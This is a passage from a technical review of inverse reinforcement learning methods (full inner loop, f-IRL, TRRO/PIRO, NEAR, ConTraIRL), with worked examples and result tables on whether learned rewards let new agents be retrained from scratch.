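Policy buffers and restarts reduce any single learner's influence, but the reward is still built from comparisons with learners. Other designs are meant to produce a reward that stops changing once the learner matches the expert, or to build the reward without a learner.

### The full inner loop

A full inner loop trains a new policy from scratch on each proposed reward, so it also serves as a retraining test. If the new policy behaves like the expert, the reward passes and the loop can stop.

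This works only if each policy starts from scratch and the experimenter saves the reward on which the successful policy trained. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) outlines a common version of the loop. It runs for a fixed number of rounds and updates the reward at the end of each, so no policy has trained on the reward it returns.

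The river example shows why a reward from such a loop doesn't fade as imitation improves. Suppose each policy trains with an entropy bonus of weight 1, so that it chooses each crossing with probability proportional to exp(reward). After each training run, the algorithm applies the maximum entropy update with a step size of 1, adding p − π to the reward, where π is the policy it has just trained.

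| Updates so far | Rewards (bridge, tunnel, ferry) | Policy trained on them | Next change, p − π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.37, −0.13, −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37, −0.13, −0.23 | 46%, 28%, 25% | 0.24, −0.08, −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.91, −0.29, −0.62 | 66%, 20%, 14% | 0.04, 0.00, −0.04 |
| Limit | 1.07, −0.19, −0.88 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0, 0, 0 |

Here, unlike in the log-ratio reward, the difference between expert and learner determines only how the reward changes. When the policy matches the expert, the reward stops changing and the accumulated reward remains, with the same gaps between crossings as log p.

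Each reward update requires a complete reinforcement learning run, so researchers stopped using the full loop when they only wanted a policy. Starting each policy from the previous one would require less interaction with the environment, but it would also weaken the test, because the policy would no longer begin by behaving like an untrained one.

A compromise would be to run the inner loop only at the end of adversarial training. The experimenter would train a new agent on the candidate reward. If the agent failed, the experimenter would add its behaviour to the discriminator's data and try again. On the walking robots, ten attempts at 50 million steps each would take 500 million steps.

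There is little direct evidence that the full loop works as a remedy. Sapora and colleagues didn't run it on their robots, and the results for exact maximum entropy IRL in *BC-IRL* varied a lot between runs.

### Joint training without an adversary

*f-IRL* was an early attempt to get what it calls a stationary reward, meaning one on which a new policy can train from scratch and still match the expert. It also fits a discriminator, but it uses the output to decide how to change a separate reward network. Each round has three steps:

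1. Train the policy with an entropy bonus on the current reward, which depends only on the state.
2. Fit the discriminator to the expert's and the learner's states, and convert its output into the ratio p(s)/q(s).
3. Raise the reward along trajectories that pass through states with high ratios, relative to other trajectories.

When the aim is to reduce the KL divergence from the expert's state distribution to the learner's, the reward's parameters move in the direction

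cov( Σₜ p(sₜ)/q(sₜ), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ) )

where the covariance is over the learner's trajectories, and ∇r is the slope of the reward with respect to its parameters. If we treat the three crossings as states, this direction is p − q, the same update as in the table above.

The formula assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current reward plus the entropy bonus. It also gives little guidance while the learner is far from the expert, because the learner's trajectories then contain few states with informative ratios. *f-IRL* therefore computes the covariance over an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories. This biases the update, but the bias disappears when the two distributions match.

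*f-IRL* used only one expert trajectory per robot in its retraining test. It also trained new policies on the finished rewards in related tasks, and reports that these rewards sped up learning where the task's own reward was sparse and exploration was hard, and transferred behaviour to environments with changed dynamics. *BC-IRL* later reported less favourable results when new agents started from unfamiliar positions.

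### A trust region for the reward

Chen and colleagues build on the same idea in Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO). For any reward r, let π_r be the policy that is optimal for r with an entropy bonus. The objective is

ℓ(r) = average of log π_r(a|s) over the expert's states and actions

TRRO's objective measures how probable the expert's choices would be for an agent fully trained on r, which is close to what the retraining test measures. Up to a constant, it also equals J(expert, r) − J(π_r, r), with the entropy bonus counted in the second return. The adversarial game uses the same gap, but with the current learner in place of π_r. In TRRO's objective, changing r also changes π_r, so a reward can't score well merely by picking out the current learner's errors.

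If the late learner's split of 80%, 15% and 5% in the river example is optimal for the current reward, that reward must be log q₂ plus a constant. With the constant set to zero, the rewards are −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00. An update adds p − q₂, which is −0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so the new rewards are −0.32, −1.85 and −2.95. The ferry's reward rises slightly but is still the lowest. By contrast, the log-ratio reward against the same learner ranks the ferry first.

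Evaluating ℓ(r) exactly would mean training a new policy for every candidate reward. TRRO compares the expert with the old policy instead and penalises large changes to the reward:

J(expert, r) − J(π_old, r) − C × (largest change in reward for any state and action)

Chen and colleagues prove that this expression never exceeds ℓ(r) and equals it at the old reward. Any new reward that raises the expression must therefore raise ℓ too, provided every policy is exactly optimal for its reward. They describe TRRO, which limits the reward's steps, as the counterpart of trust region policy optimisation, which GAIL uses to limit its policy steps.

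However, the proven value of C is so large that the best choice is always to leave the reward unchanged, and the guarantee holds for that reason. With three crossings, no later steps and rewards no larger than 3, C is about 58. If the old policy is the late learner, changing each reward by 0.1 can raise the first two terms by at most 0.02, while the penalty is 5.8. The penalty outweighs any gain in every environment, because the gap can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if no reward changes by more than ε, and C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ).

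Chen and colleagues note that the search can stall at the old reward but treat this as outside their scope. They also tried the theoretical constant C, about 111,000, in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The final return was 19.1, compared with 313.6 when they let the penalty adapt.

The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), uses the adaptive penalty. The penalty's weight rises when the reward changes by more than a target amount and falls when it changes by less. In the main experiments, each iteration trains the existing policy for one more round of SAC and then takes one gradient step on the reward. The policy is therefore only approximately optimal for the current reward.

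If the policy falls behind the reward's changes, the reward depends on the learner again. Suppose the early learner is optimal for the current reward but stops improving while the reward receives ten more updates of p − q₁. An agent fully trained on the resulting reward would take the bridge on 99% of trips, well above the expert's 70%. PIRO's penalty makes this less likely by slowing the reward's changes so that the policy can keep up, which is a better argument for the algorithm than the theorem is.

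The table gives average true returns over five runs, with one expert trajectory per robot. Maximum likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) is an earlier method with the same objective minus the penalty.

| | Expert | GAIL | f-IRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 980 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 470 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 244 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
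| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 362 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | −1 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

ML-IRL already came close to the expert on most robots, so the penalty can't explain most of PIRO's advantage over GAIL. The low scores for f-IRL conflict with its original results, in which it beat its competitors on most tasks and did especially well on Ant. Chen and colleagues changed only the batch size and number of training steps from f-IRL's original settings, but those changes may have lowered its scores.

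They present these scores as evidence of reward recovery as well as imitation. But they don't report training new agents on the finished rewards for these robots, so the scores measure only the policies that trained alongside the rewards. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration across their tasks, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL. They say faster convergence makes up for the extra time.

Two smaller experiments examine the reward itself. In a 7-by-7 grid where the true reward was minus the distance to a target, the learned reward closely resembled the true one. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, Chen and colleagues learned a reward in still air and used it to obtain a policy for windy conditions. Their pictures show mostly successful landings and a few failures. This is encouraging, but they report no success rate and don't test another method's reward, so the experiment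 can't show whether PIRO's rewards are more reusable than GAIL's.

### Learning the reward before the policy

Diwan and colleagues avoid dependence on the learner by training the reward before any policy exists. Their method, Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR), uses only the expert's recorded motions.

Let x be an expert transition, which here is a pair of successive states. The algorithm adds random noise of size σ to obtain x′, then trains a network e whose slope at x′ should point back towards x. For one noise size, the training loss is

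½ × average of ‖(x − x′)/σ² − ∇e(x′, σ)‖

with the sign of e chosen so that it is highest near the expert's motions. Training averages this loss over 50 noise sizes between 20 and 0.01.

The result approximates the logarithm of the density of the noisy expert data, up to a constant. This is a blurred version of log p, which a density-aware discriminator is trained to estimate, but here the estimate is made without a learner. The noise also produces training examples just outside the demonstrations. If the ford lay close to the expert's data, the network would be trained on noisy samples there and would learn to give it a lower reward.

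The policy then trains on e with PPO, while an *annealing* rule adjusts the noise level:

```
level ← the widest noise
repeat:
    train the policy for a while on e at this level
    progress ← average reward now / average reward
               just after the last switch − 1
    if progress > α:  switch to the next narrower noise
    if progress < −α: switch back to the next wider noise
```

Wide noise is meant to give a poor policy some guidance while its motions are still far from the expert's, and narrow noise to then bring a better policy closer to the expert's exact motions.

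In practice, annealing changes less than this description suggests. Diwan and colleagues use a single network, e(x), for all noise sizes and define e(x, σ) as e(x)/σ. Switching levels therefore multiplies the reward by a constant, about 1.17 per level, and does not change how it ranks motions. This fits their finding that annealing made little difference over a fixed noise level for walking and running. For a crane pose, annealing reduced the average error from 1.38 to 0.94 metres, but the results at the fixed level had a standard deviation of 0.8 across runs.

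Rescaling can still affect learning because the algorithm subtracts the agent's recent average reward and then squashes large values. The reward the agent receives therefore depends on its own progress, but e(x) stays fixed, and another agent could use e(x) unchanged.

### How the fixed reward compares with an adversarial one

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), the method related to GAIL whose rewards varied in their paused-policy experiment. The table gives the pose error in metres, averaged over five runs. Pose error measures how far the simulated character's body parts are from the expert's, after adjusting for differences in timing.

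| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR's smoothness was also closer to the expert's in four of the six motions. These scores come from the 20 highest-reward rollouts out of several thousand, so they describe each policy's better episodes.

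NEAR finishes learning its reward before training any policy, so each policy is a new agent trained on a frozen reward. Its ordinary results are therefore also a retraining test in the original environment. With many clips, these agents imitated about as well as AMP's policies, which had the advantage of training alongside their discriminator. The comparison would test learner dependence more directly if it also included new agents trained on AMP's final discriminator.

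The test was in one important respect easier than the one on the walking robots. Diwan and colleagues started each episode from a random state in the expert's recordings and ended it if the character fell over. A new agent therefore spent much of its time near the demonstrations, where the reward is most reliable, and didn't have to reach them from a standing start.

Learning a fixed reward added little training time. For walking, the reward took about 10 minutes to train and the policy 15, compared with 18 minutes for AMP's joint training. A second agent could reuse the reward and skip the first 10 minutes. Diwan and colleagues also combined rewards learned from different motions to train a character to walk while waving.

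### Where a fixed reward fails

A fixed reward isn't updated in response to an agent's mistakes. The widest noise has to cover whatever an untrained policy might do, and the network has no training data beyond that range. If the network happens to give a high reward to some strange posture there, every new agent may find that posture. A full inner loop would correct the reward in the next round.

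Random noise is also a poor substitute for examples of real failure. It disturbs each feature of a motion independently, whereas a stumbling character's limbs move together in particular ways. Noisy samples may therefore rarely resemble a stumble, even if they are as far from the expert's data as a stumble is.

NEAR also has trouble when data are scarce. It did worse than AMP on both motions that had only one clip, which Diwan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning a whole distribution from so little data. A discriminator needs less data because it only has to tell two sets of motions apart.

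Even with a perfect estimate of log p, an agent without an entropy bonus won't reproduce the expert's proportions, as the river example showed. A character might do best by staying in the most common part of a motion. This may be why NEAR's character moved at only 0.01 metres per second for the left punch, compared with 0.16 for the expert and 0.06 for AMP's character, although a policy could also stop moving for other reasons. Both methods could get stuck when the recordings contained the same movement equally often in both directions, since the reward then doesn't favour either direction.

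### Separating the goal from the dynamics

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) keeps the adversarial game but gives the reward a structure meant to help it transfer. It splits each environment into its *dynamics*, such as which of a robot's legs work, and its *goal*, such as walking forwards. For example, the algorithm might be given demonstrations of the HalfCheetah robot running forwards with only its front leg and walking forwards with only its back leg, and then have to make it walk forwards with only its front leg.

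Two networks turn each state into short vectors, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. The reward is

reward = (dynamics vector · expert average for these dynamics) + (goal vector · expert average for this goal)

Each dot product is high when the learner's state resembles the expert's. The averages use only expert states from the same phase of the movement, such as standing or running, and the environment supplies the phase labels.

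One part of the training loss groups expert states that share a phase and either their dynamics or their goal. This part doesn't involve the learner, so it should preserve some structure even when imitation is nearly perfect. Another part separates the expert's states from the learner's, which lets the learner influence the reward, as in GAIL.

In new combinations of dynamics and goals, ConTraIRL's policies earned 93% of the expert's return on Ant, 95% on HalfCheetah, 96% on Walker and 97% on Swimmer. When a single network handled both dynamics and goals, the percentages for Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker fell to 27%, 59% and 58%, so separating the two clearly helped. Like the multi-task training on the robot arm, the method shares one reward across many settings, including 44 training combinations for Ant. In a harder test, a simulated robot fed people, gave them drinks or scratched an itch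 while avoiding a pillar. ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time in new combinations, compared with 31% for the best competing method.

These results depended on demonstrations from the new combination itself. Gui and colleagues gave every method a random 20% of the states from one expert trajectory there. On HalfCheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 95% to 53% when this share was cut to 10%, and to 27% when it was cut to 5%. With no such states, the score was 4%, about the same as for the other methods.

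The algorithm also includes the new combination in training from the start. Its policy for that combination trains together with the reward, and the networks keep learning from that policy's behaviour. Gui and colleagues don't describe training a separate agent on the frozen reward, and a method can score well in their test without learning a reusable reward. One competing method, which matches the expert's expected future features without learning an explicit reward, still earned 88% to 90% of the expert's return on the same four robots.
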